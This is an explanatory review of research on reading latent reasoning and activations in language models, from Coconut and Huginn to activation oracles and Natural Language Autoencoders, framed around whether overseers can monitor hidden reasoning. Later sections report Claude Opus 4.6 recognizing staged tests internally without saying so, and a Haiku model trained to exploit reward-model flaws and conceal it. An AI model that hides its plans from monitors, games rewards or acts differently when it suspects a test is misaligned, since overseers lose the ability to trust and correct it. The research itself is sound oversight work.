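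Coconut and CODI still beat written reasoning on ProsQA. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models to answer immediately, after writing out steps, or after six latent thoughts, using the same data for all three modes. The Coconut version of GPT-2 solved 94.2% of ProsQA puzzles both with and without latent thoughts, compared with 88.2% when it wrote out its steps. The advantage therefore came from the training, as Coconut's own control experiments with filler tokens had suggested.

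In mathematics, only one of the four three-way models, CODI on GPT-2, clearly benefited from its thoughts, scoring 33.7% with them and 27.8% without. The other three did about as well or slightly better when they answered immediately. So although a model that has learned to depend on its thoughts will do badly if it loses them, a similar model can learn to do nearly as well without any.

A high score on PrOntoQA may not require reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a solver can get every puzzle right by counting words. If Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus, the solver picks whichever word appears more often in the puzzle, then does the same for the next choice. They did not show that the models do this.

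### Decoding a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode thoughts only in mathematics, where the models used them. Their main tool, vocabulary projection (also called the logit lens), scores every token in the vocabulary against a thought, so researchers can see which score highest. Coconut skips this scoring step while it is thinking.

In one problem, Carmen does three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The usual solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut's version of GPT-2, the first thought gave high scores to 3 and 10, and the second gave its highest score to 30. The fourth gave high scores to 5 and 8, and the fifth gave its highest score to 40. After the last thought, the top token was 70.

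Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program to check more than a thousand problems. It starts from the answer and works backward through a reference solution, looking for each number among the ten highest-scoring tokens of a thought. The numbers used in a step must appear before its result. Because many problems have several valid solutions, the program accepts up to ten for each.

The program found a complete solution for 93% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, and for 65% to 71% with the other three models. For comparison, it also searched for five solutions taken at random from other problems with the same number of steps. It found one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time, so the top ten tokens are not broad enough to fit just any solution.

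In the figures of 65% to 93%, numbers in the question count as available to the model, which is reasonable because it can attend to the question. But this means that for a two-step problem, the program has to find only one intermediate result in the thoughts. When the numbers going into each step also had to appear in the thoughts, the figure fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to between 8% and 17% for the other three models. The thoughts of those three mostly contain results, so a reader has to work out where the results came from.

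Some of the failures come from the search rather than the model. In a problem about crabs, Monic has 36, Rani has 46 and Bo has 40. The reference solution adds Monic's and Bo's crabs to get 76, then adds Rani's to get 122. Coconut's thoughts contained 36 and 46 but never 76, so the model probably added all three numbers at once, which is a valid method that the search didn't check for.

Even a complete trace shows only the steps of the reasoning. The thoughts about Carmen's puzzles show that the model got 30 and then 40, as a pupil would, but not how it multiplied 10 by 3. Like the models that add on circles, it may have carried out a human-like step in a way no person would.

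### Checking a trace without a reference solution

An overseer usually has no reference solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, forward chaining, which proposes possible steps and tests them by changing the question.

In one example, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The top number in CODI's third thought is 17. The program tries combinations of the available numbers and finds two that give 17: 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. It then changes one number in the question at a time, runs the model again and checks the same thought.

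| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Number in the third thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits every row. That step passed all three of the program's official tests, two of which changed 22 and one of which changed 5. The same procedure confirmed 22 + 17 = 39 in the fifth thought and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer, giving a full solution without anyone having to supply it in advance.

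For Coconut on GPT-2, forward chaining found a trace for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass at least one of three tests, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. Passing one test is weak evidence, since the false step in the medals problem also does so. Coconut's rates were up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2, while CODI's changed by no more than 8. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the method can verify a trace for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate was up to 62 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

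### Why wrong answers matter most

People most need to read a model's reasoning when something has gone wrong, which is also when the traces are least available. If a program works, its owner may never ask how the model designed it, but if it deletes a customer's records, the owner will want to know which step failed.

Sometimes the thoughts do reveal the mistake. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. Coconut's second thought contained 40, the correct total of her allowance. But a later thought contained 140, the model's answer, which came from adding 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. The correct answer, 60, was also among the ten highest-scoring tokens at the end, so the program counted the reference solution as present. It found a reference solution for 24% to 36% of wrong answers, so finding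 the right steps in a model's thoughts doesn't guarantee that the model followed them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a missing trace could be a warning, because models seem to skip steps when they get a problem wrong. The warning is less useful when the model rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a method verifies traces for 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model gets 500 of 1,000 problems right, 450 answers will have no trace, and 350 of those (78%) will be wrong. If it gets 990 right, 205 answers will have no trace but only 7 of them (3%) will be wrong, so an overseer would be investigating mostly false alarms.

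A wrong answer in arithmetic is also different from misconduct, and none of these models had a harmful plan to conceal. A model that did might perform every step competently, and its thoughts could then be as easy to decode as those behind a correct sum. Or it might have learned to keep the plan out of its thoughts.

### What a decoded number shows about cause

Finding the number 17 in a thought shows that a researcher can extract it, but not that the model uses it. The number could be a by-product that reliably accompanies the computation without contributing to the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their evidence correlational for this reason. Forward chaining goes further by showing that the number changes in the right way when the question does, but a by-product would change too.

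To show that a thought affects the answer, researchers have to change the thought and see whether the answer changes. Replacing thoughts with averages shows that the mathematical models use something in their thoughts that is specific to each problem, but not which part. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also describe a more precise experiment by Cywiński and colleagues (2025), who studied CODI on Llama 3.2-1B with three-step problems. The third and fifth thoughts held the first two intermediate results. Swapping in activations from other runs confirmed that the model needed those results to answer. This is the best evidence that CODI calculates through the numbers people can decode, though it covers only one model and one type of problem.

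Another study they describe, by Liang and Pan (2026), found that CODI's thoughts contained all the intermediate results in short chains of calculations but lacked the middle results in longer ones. The model also did the last step while producing the answer, after its thoughts had ended, so a reader who looked only at the thoughts would have missed that step.

### Do continuous thoughts search in parallel?

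In theory, a continuous thought can hold every place a search has reached so far. Hao and colleagues believed Coconut had learned to search this way on ProsQA. They interrupted its continuous thoughts, made it continue in writing, and measured the probability of each category it might name next.

In an example from Hao and colleagues, Alex belongs to four categories, including "lempus" and "grimpus". After one thought, the model gave its highest probability, only 0.33, to lempus. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which can be reached from grimpus but not from lempus. A model that followed only the most probable category at each step would not have reached rorpus. Hao and colleagues took this as a sign of breadth-first search.

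Dilgren and Wiegreffe object that Coconut's training replaced the written steps gradually, which also trained it to continue in writing after one or two thoughts. The probabilities may therefore show what Coconut does when it is made to write, rather than how it reaches its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that the most prominent category in its thoughts was usually the final answer.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested the claim on four pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one point. They also measured how strongly each thought pointed to the correct next step, to incorrect next steps and to the final answer. When a model reasoned in writing, the signal for the correct next step was strongest until the end, when the signal for the final answer became strongest.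 In Coconut, the signal for the final answer was strongest from the beginning. The model seems to have solved the puzzle while reading it and then copied the answer from thought to thought.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got a different result with small models they trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzle, with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. The models' thoughts gave more weight to the correct next step but still gave substantial weight to the alternatives, as a parallel search would. Without its thoughts, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%.

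That drop probably exaggerates how much information the thoughts contain. Choosing at random between the two candidates in a puzzle would score 50%, so at 13.8% the model must often have named something other than either candidate. It had learned to name the first place on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. Stopping it early may therefore have made it name an earlier place. The size of the drop also varied between runs, and three runs of the two-layer model averaged 30.9% without thoughts. Still, the models clearly depended on their thoughts in a way the pretrained ones did not.

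Pretraining on text may discourage parallel search. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed Pythia-1B, a small language model, an equal mixture of several tokens. By its last layers, the model had mostly settled on one prediction, whereas a copy with random weights had not. Checkpoints from Pythia's training showed that this tendency developed gradually. Predicting text rewards a model for choosing one next word, so it may learn to reduce a mixture to one option even when keeping the mixture would help.

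They found something similar in QwQ-32B, a much larger model, using Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training. At each step, it feeds the model an average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single token. Replacing one of these mixtures with its most likely token barely changed the model's hidden states. The average similarity between the original and changed states was 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In most mixtures, one token already had nearly all the weight. When the weight was more evenly split, it was often between punctuation marks or prepositions rather than between different lines of reasoning.

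Width also mattered. Among models trained from scratch with about 15 million parameters each, a two-layer model with 768 numbers per hidden state scored 96.0%, while a twelve-layer model with 320 scored 72.4%. The narrower model still scored 70.0% without its latent thoughts. This fits the theory, which requires wide vectors.

Experiments have so far found parallel search, the most discussed example of reasoning unlike a person's, only in small models trained on one kind of puzzle. The pretrained models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested used something closer to a shortcut.

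### Tests on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasoning in larger models causes their answers. They swapped the reasoning for one MMLU question with the reasoning for another, then checked whether the answer changed.

| Model | Written steps: accuracy before and after swap | Coconut: accuracy before and after swap | Answers changed (written / Coconut) |
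|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% / 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% / 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% / 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% / 23.1% |

Swapping in written reasoning from elsewhere misled the models badly, but swapping in continuous thoughts hardly affected them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders. However, they had trained these models to use continuous thoughts on PrOntoQA, where Coconut doesn't need them, so the models had little reason to learn to put useful information in them. They then tested the models on very different questions. The experiment shows that continuous thoughts can be empty, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a task requires them.

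In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Coconut on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was C about 75% of the time. When it answered wrongly, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model trained on balanced answers. Coconut can therefore learn a shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show that continuous thoughts make shortcuts more likely, because the researchers didn't train a model to reason in writing on the same biased questions.

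Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They compared the thoughts of Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to the hidden states of a model writing out the same solution. A linear formula could approximately convert one into the other, and decoding a thought gave the expected token 38% of the time. They interpret the thoughts as compressed but faithful versions of written steps. However, some resemblance is likely in any case, because both sets of states come from models working on the same question.

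Their interventions support a weaker conclusion:

| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early thought toward one linked to the answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early thought to make the correct answer likelier | 24.1% |
| Substitute all the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Substitute the written steps from another problem | 95.0% |

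Removing the thoughts changed only about a tenth of the answers, far fewer than expected if the thoughts carried the reasoning. The two targeted edits changed more, but they were designed to push the model toward an answer. They show that a thought can influence the output, as almost any input can, but not that the model was already using it that way. Chang and colleagues also argue that thoughts from another problem transfer a plan, because 48.3% of these substitutions moved the model toward the other problem's answer. But if a model can only move toward or away from that answer, chance alone would produce about 50%.

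The researchers then used what they had learned to adjust the models' thoughts during reasoning. Every method they tried raised accuracy, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The gains were small but consistent across three models and several tests, so the structure the researchers found is probably real, even if the models rely on it only a little.

### Orbits in Huginn's loops

Looped models need different methods because they update a hidden state with each loop instead of producing a series of separate thoughts. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 loops and plotted how each token's state moved along the six directions in which the states varied most.

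Many states moved toward one point and stayed there, while others moved in circles. In a problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", the state for "3" soon began to orbit. In a different question, the state for "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern Geiping and colleagues call a slider. They suggest that orbits might help with arithmetic, much as circles do in ordinary models, and that a slider could count loops. The same shapes appeared when Huginn started from different random numbers, so they don't depend on one particular starting point. But these interpretations rest on a few examples, and nobody altered an orbit to see whether the answer changed.

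Orbits are also rare. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied Huginn, the smaller Ouro and two other looped models. They found that the vast majority of tokens settle at a fixed point, except in Ouro, which was trained with only four loops and was still drifting after 128. According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), Huginn's tokens settle after different numbers of loops, and not necessarily in reading order. Researchers can use a fixed point to tell when a calculation has finished, but not to identify the calculation.

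Blayney and colleagues also compared what the layers do. In an ordinary model, the early and middle layers tend to combine information from different words, while later ones refine the prediction. Most of the looped models went through a similar sequence on every loop, so researchers may be able to reuse interpretability methods developed for ordinary models. Huginn was again an exception, with a pattern that did not match any ordinary model the team knew of.

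### Looking for intermediate results in Huginn

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tried to read Huginn's states with the logit lens and with the coda lens, which first passes a state through Huginn's two final layers.

The two lenses often decoded the same state differently. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse" for an arithmetic problem, while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first core layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers, while the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". A researcher using only one lens could easily have mistaken a readable state for gibberish.

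The researchers next tested whether Huginn works through steps in order. To work out 2 × 3 + 1, a model reasoning as people do would get 6 and then 7, so 6 should become prominent in its states before 7 does. They used 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly without writing down any steps. The intermediate and final results both became prominent within the first few loops, with the final result ahead from the start. At around the sixth loop, the intermediate result briefly overtook the final one in most cases. This might mean that Huginn was checking its answer, but the researchers left that question for future work.

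These problems are so simple that Huginn may not have needed steps to solve them. But it got only 19% of the full set right, and without written steps it never reached 5% on GSM8k, whether it ran 4 loops or 256. There may not have been much hidden reasoning to find. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* does not rule out reasoning in a form its lenses can't detect. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), which also summarizes later work, calls the evidence for a literal chain of thought inside looped models "mixed and depth-dependent".

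### Models that did not learn from written solutions

The clearest human-like steps come from Coconut and CODI, which both learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say this training may be why the models' thoughts are readable, and warn that vocabulary projection could fail on models that learn latent reasoning differently.

For comparison, Hao and colleagues trained a model to learn continuous thoughts from questions and answers alone, but it did no better than a model that answered immediately, so there was little reasoning to decode. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues came closer to a useful comparison by training models from scratch that never had to reproduce a whole written solution. These models' thoughts were less human in form because they held several options at once, but researchers could still decode them. However, the models were trained on which place came next at each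 step, so they were still given the steps of a solution, though not in sentences.

Huginn, which learned to loop from ordinary text, has the least readable states of any model in these studies. We would expect this if training on written solutions makes latent reasoning readable. But Huginn's design also differs from Coconut's, and its training text would have included some worked solutions, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Reinforcement learning offers a better test. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite a method by Butt and colleagues (2026) that uses it to train continuous thoughts and does about as well as written reasoning in mathematics. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say researchers should examine these models next.

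Decoding also becomes harder as tasks become less like school arithmetic. Forward chaining requires a problem that divides into steps, a short list of possible operations, and distinct numbers that each fit in a single token. Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems qualified. Tasks such as fixing a computer program or choosing between diagnoses would meet few of these conditions.

Longer solutions were harder to find, even when a reference was available. For correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2, the backward search succeeded on 99% of two-step problems but only 38% of five-step ones. For CODI on GPT-2, it fell from 85% to 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think these models have trouble keeping track of long solutions, so a more capable model's steps might be easier to find. But a more capable model might also combine more steps in each thought, as Coconut did with the crabs, and leave fewer intermediate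 results to find.

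## Can a model's internal states be translated into words?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode Coconut's arithmetic by looking for numbers, but someone investigating why a model deleted a file may not know what to look for. Researchers have built more general translators. These range from a lookup in the model's vocabulary to language models that describe an activation in full sentences, and the translators that can express more are harder to check.

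### Lenses, probes and dictionaries

The simplest method is the logit lens, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe used on Coconut's thoughts. It takes a hidden state *h* from any layer and ranks every token, using the conversion that the model normally applies at the top layer:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*h*))

Here norm rescales the state, *W* is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. According to *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), the result shows which token the model would produce if it had to answer from that layer. The lens needs no training, but it assumes that early layers represent information the same way the last one does. They often don't, which is one reason Huginn's states can look like gibberish.

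A tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate conversion for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays an objection from Gurnee and colleagues, who found that a tuned lens tends to skip unspoken intermediate steps and show the final answer. If a model has to work out that Dallas is in Texas before naming the state capital, the lens might show "Austin" but miss "Texas", the step that someone checking the reasoning most needs to see.

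A probe tests for one property that a researcher has chosen. To build a probe for false statements, the researcher collects activations from many true and false statements and finds weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w* · *h* + *b* is positive when the activation vector *h* comes from a false statement and negative when it comes from a true one. This assumes that the labels are right and that the difference lies along a single direction. Probes take so little compute that they can run on every token, but a probe for false statements won't reveal a plan that researchers didn't think to look for.

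With a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, with most of the *a* values equal to zero

A dictionary for the open model Qwen3.6-27B has about 131,000 entries. A person or another model labels an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the model's internal states, so nothing requires the entries to be understandable. Labels are usually tested by how well they predict where an entry will be active, and a label can pass this test by describing something that merely accompanies the real cause. For example, an entry labeled "legal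 contracts" might actually respond to numbered clauses, in which case it could also activate on a recipe with numbered steps, where the label would predict no activity.

Šekrst and Geld prefer to test an explanation by changing the model's internal states and checking the effect. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". If the label "Texas" had been wrong, the replacement probably wouldn't have had this effect. The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate Claude, but the researchers measured the effect in Claude itself. However, this method takes a lot of human work for each prompt.

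### Asking questions about an activation

In LatentQA, a language model takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wide range of tasks. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation *v* to the oracle's own state *h*:

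*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

The scaling gives the added activation the same length as the oracle's own state, so activations from different layers have a similar strength.

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three types. In the first, it answered questions about instructions that the examined model had received, such as the tone it should take. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicted the words just before or after the activation, a task that needs no human labels.

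Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on twenty versions of Google's Gemma that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examined the model's internal states. The words appeared nowhere in the prompts, so the oracle could not have found them just by reconstructing the text. On a test involving hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier tools 52%. But most of the oracle's guesses at the secret words were wrong, and someone who didn't already know a word couldn't tell which guesses to trust.

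Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and found that rewording a question could change scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, confidently invented a story about memorable brand names. A question hints at what a plausible answer would look like, and because the oracle is also a capable language model, it may answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this possibility.

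Oracles also need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the right description of most hidden states. Christiano and colleagues raised the theoretical version of this problem when they discussed training a translator on cases people can label.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, published in May 2026, uses a round trip from activation to text and back instead of known answers. One language model, the verbalizer, takes an activation in place of a word embedding and describes it in four or five short passages. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

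Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², where *z* is a description that the verbalizer writes for *h*

The reconstructor, *R*, learns by ordinary regression, which moves its output slightly closer to the original activation with each training step. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a series of separate word choices that can't be adjusted gradually in the same way. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that gave the closest reconstructions.

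Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0.

A fresh copy of a model writes nonsense when it gets an activation instead of a word, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be representing at the end of each one. Training both networks on these guesses gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing from moving too far from its initial style.

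As reconstruction improved, the descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew some of the information the activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

The most useful results came from investigations of model behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. In one case, the descriptions of its internal states mentioned Russian even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

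They also edited descriptions to see if the model's behavior would change to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed related words to fit, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's state. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines made little sense.

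### Did Claude know it was being tested?

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic put it in staged situations to see whether it would behave badly. In one, the model had evidence that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and in the published transcript it never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

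To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, described the activations in words, and used a language model to check the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized a test. One such sign was enough to count the response. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of cases in a coding test for destructive actions, though the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training.

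Because the language model checks 50 tokens, wrongly flagging even one token in a thousand would lead it to flag about 5% of responses by mistake. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such mistakes were rarer than that, so the 16% and 26% probably reflect a real difference. As expected, the measure also rose when researchers pushed the model's activations toward awareness of testing, fell when they pushed them away from it, and tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic.

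Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but not that it must be a belief about being tested. A state that recorded how artificial a prompt looked, or whether it was formatted like a benchmark, would differ in the same way. One published example counted as awareness describes the text as "Consistent with swebench task format", which shows that the model recognized a format and perhaps nothing more. Anthropic doesn't treat the percentages as measures of how strongly the model believed anything. On the blackmail test, awareness appeared less often in the method's results than in the model's own words, because the 50 tokens usually missed the short passage where the model mentioned a test.

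Another experiment tested the autoencoder on a model whose hidden motive was already known. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training, such as a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI investigator had to find this motive. With the autoencoder but no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The choice of layer mattered, because the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular flaws but not the motive connecting them.

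### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements. Researchers can catch some of these by comparing the descriptions with the text the model was reading. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about details. In one example, the description correctly identified the text's subject as Korean historical records but named a source that the text didn't mention.

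Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, which are more often true. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show which individual claims were true. All these figures are for claims about the text. Claims about what the model is planning or suspecting are harder to check and may not be as accurate.

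The training objective also doesn't require descriptions to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers wrote garbled text while the FVE continued to rise. The finished versions don't seem to rely on a hidden code, since shuffling their descriptions, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. But their writing got steadily worse during training.

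Other researchers tested how much the method depends on Claude's initial guesses, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one version, every guess ended with the declaration that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 rounds, presumably because it used up space without helping to identify the activation. In another, they asked Claude to make its guesses false:

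| Initial guesses | FVE after training | Claims that fit the text, before reinforcement learning | Claims that fit the text, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstructed activations almost equally well, though nearly all of one version's statements were false. Training also made the ordinary version's claims less accurate as its reconstructions improved. This may be because the reconstructor relies mostly on a few correct words. Even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a version trained only on the part of the description about that word reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn.

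This experiment shows that a high FVE isn't enough to distinguish a truthful translator from one that makes nearly everything up. It doesn't show that 99% of what Anthropic's tool writes is false, because it used a small, older model and much less data than Anthropic did, and even its ordinary version was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6.

The general reason, according to Šekrst and Geld, is that a description can identify a state without explaining it. A shop's computer can use a barcode to find the right tin of soup, but nobody can learn from the barcode what soup tastes like. They raise a similar doubt about one of the editing experiments. Anthropic told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference to the model's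 activations, it gave odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the added vector may have worked like a new instruction. The experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but it could be a belief, a memory of the instructions or a tendency toward certain answers.

Outside researchers can investigate this on a public website that Lin and Chanin (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. Anyone can use the site's autoencoders for two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lin and Chanin also ask for better benchmarks that are hard to game.

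### Example texts that anyone can check

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, take a different approach. Their model, called a MAEM, doesn't describe an activation. It writes passages that produce a similar activation when the original model reads them. A passage *x* gets this score for a target direction *v*:

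*s*(*v*, *x*) = the largest value of cos(*v*, *h*ₜ(*x*)) over all tokens *t*

Here *h*ₜ(*x*) is the original model's activation at token *t* of the passage. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The MAEM first learns from pairs of directions and texts, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for high scores. Since the scores come from the original model, anyone with a copy of that model can check a passage's score in one forward pass.

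For example, the original model read a sentence about a woman who kept a ration book in a drawer after a telegram arrived and the letters stopped. From the activation at the final period, the MAEM wrote a passage about a woman who never spoke of the war after a man didn't come back from it, though the original sentence doesn't mention a war. The researchers selected this example, which is one of the better ones.

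The test used a single MAEM, built from Qwen3.6-27B. With the average activation subtracted, its passages had a similarity to the target of 0.80 on the first try and 0.87 for the best of 64 tries. The best match in 10 million tokens of ordinary web text scored 0.60. Descriptions from a Natural Language Autoencoder scored between 0.64 and 0.74, but the autoencoder was trained to write for a reconstructor, not for this test.

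A more practical test used directions that represent known concepts. Another AI saw eight passages and had to choose the right concept from ten. It was right for 95.8% of 334 concepts using the MAEM, 92.8% using the autoencoder and 61.4% using passages from web text. On 119 directions for personality traits and behaviors, it was right for 85.7% using the autoencoder and 83.7% using the MAEM. Neither difference between the two tools was statistically significant.

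A forward pass can show that a passage activates a direction, but not which part of the passage is responsible. A story about a shopper whose cart has a bad wheel could activate the direction because of the shop, the wheel or the shopper's resignation. Comparing several passages helps, but the MAEM's passages tend to resemble one another. When another model used them to describe entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the descriptions covered only 38% of the new texts that activated those entries, compared with 71% for descriptions based on ordinary text.

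The MAEM also failed to activate 6.5% of the dictionary entries it was tested on, even with 64 attempts at each. It had much more trouble with entries about position in lists and tables than with entries about topics. In another test, the researchers trained the model to produce certain words after a trigger, and the MAEM wrote passages from the direction that detects the trigger. 35% of these passages named the trigger when it was an ordinary word such as "Norway", but none did when it was a three-digit code.

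De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that these directions would be hard to translate with any tool that works from a single vector, because their meaning depends on the context. If so, translation would be weakest on the bookkeeping that long calculations need, such as keeping track of which row of a table the model has reached.

### Does a model have an inner monologue?

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also report that a MAEM can put part of a model's "workspace inner monologue" into words. Gurnee and colleagues published the finding of this workspace in July 2026. They used a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which corrects for differences between layers without training on the model's answers.

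To build it, they measure how a small change to an intermediate state would change the model's final states, both at the same token and at later ones. They then average the results over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(intermediate)

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

A high score for a word means that the state tends to make the model say that word at some point, though not necessarily next. Only a few of these word-linked directions are strongly active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that these directions together act as a workspace that many parts of the model can use.

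Their best evidence comes from changing these directions. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The direction for "spider" became active, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. One edit, replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China", changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

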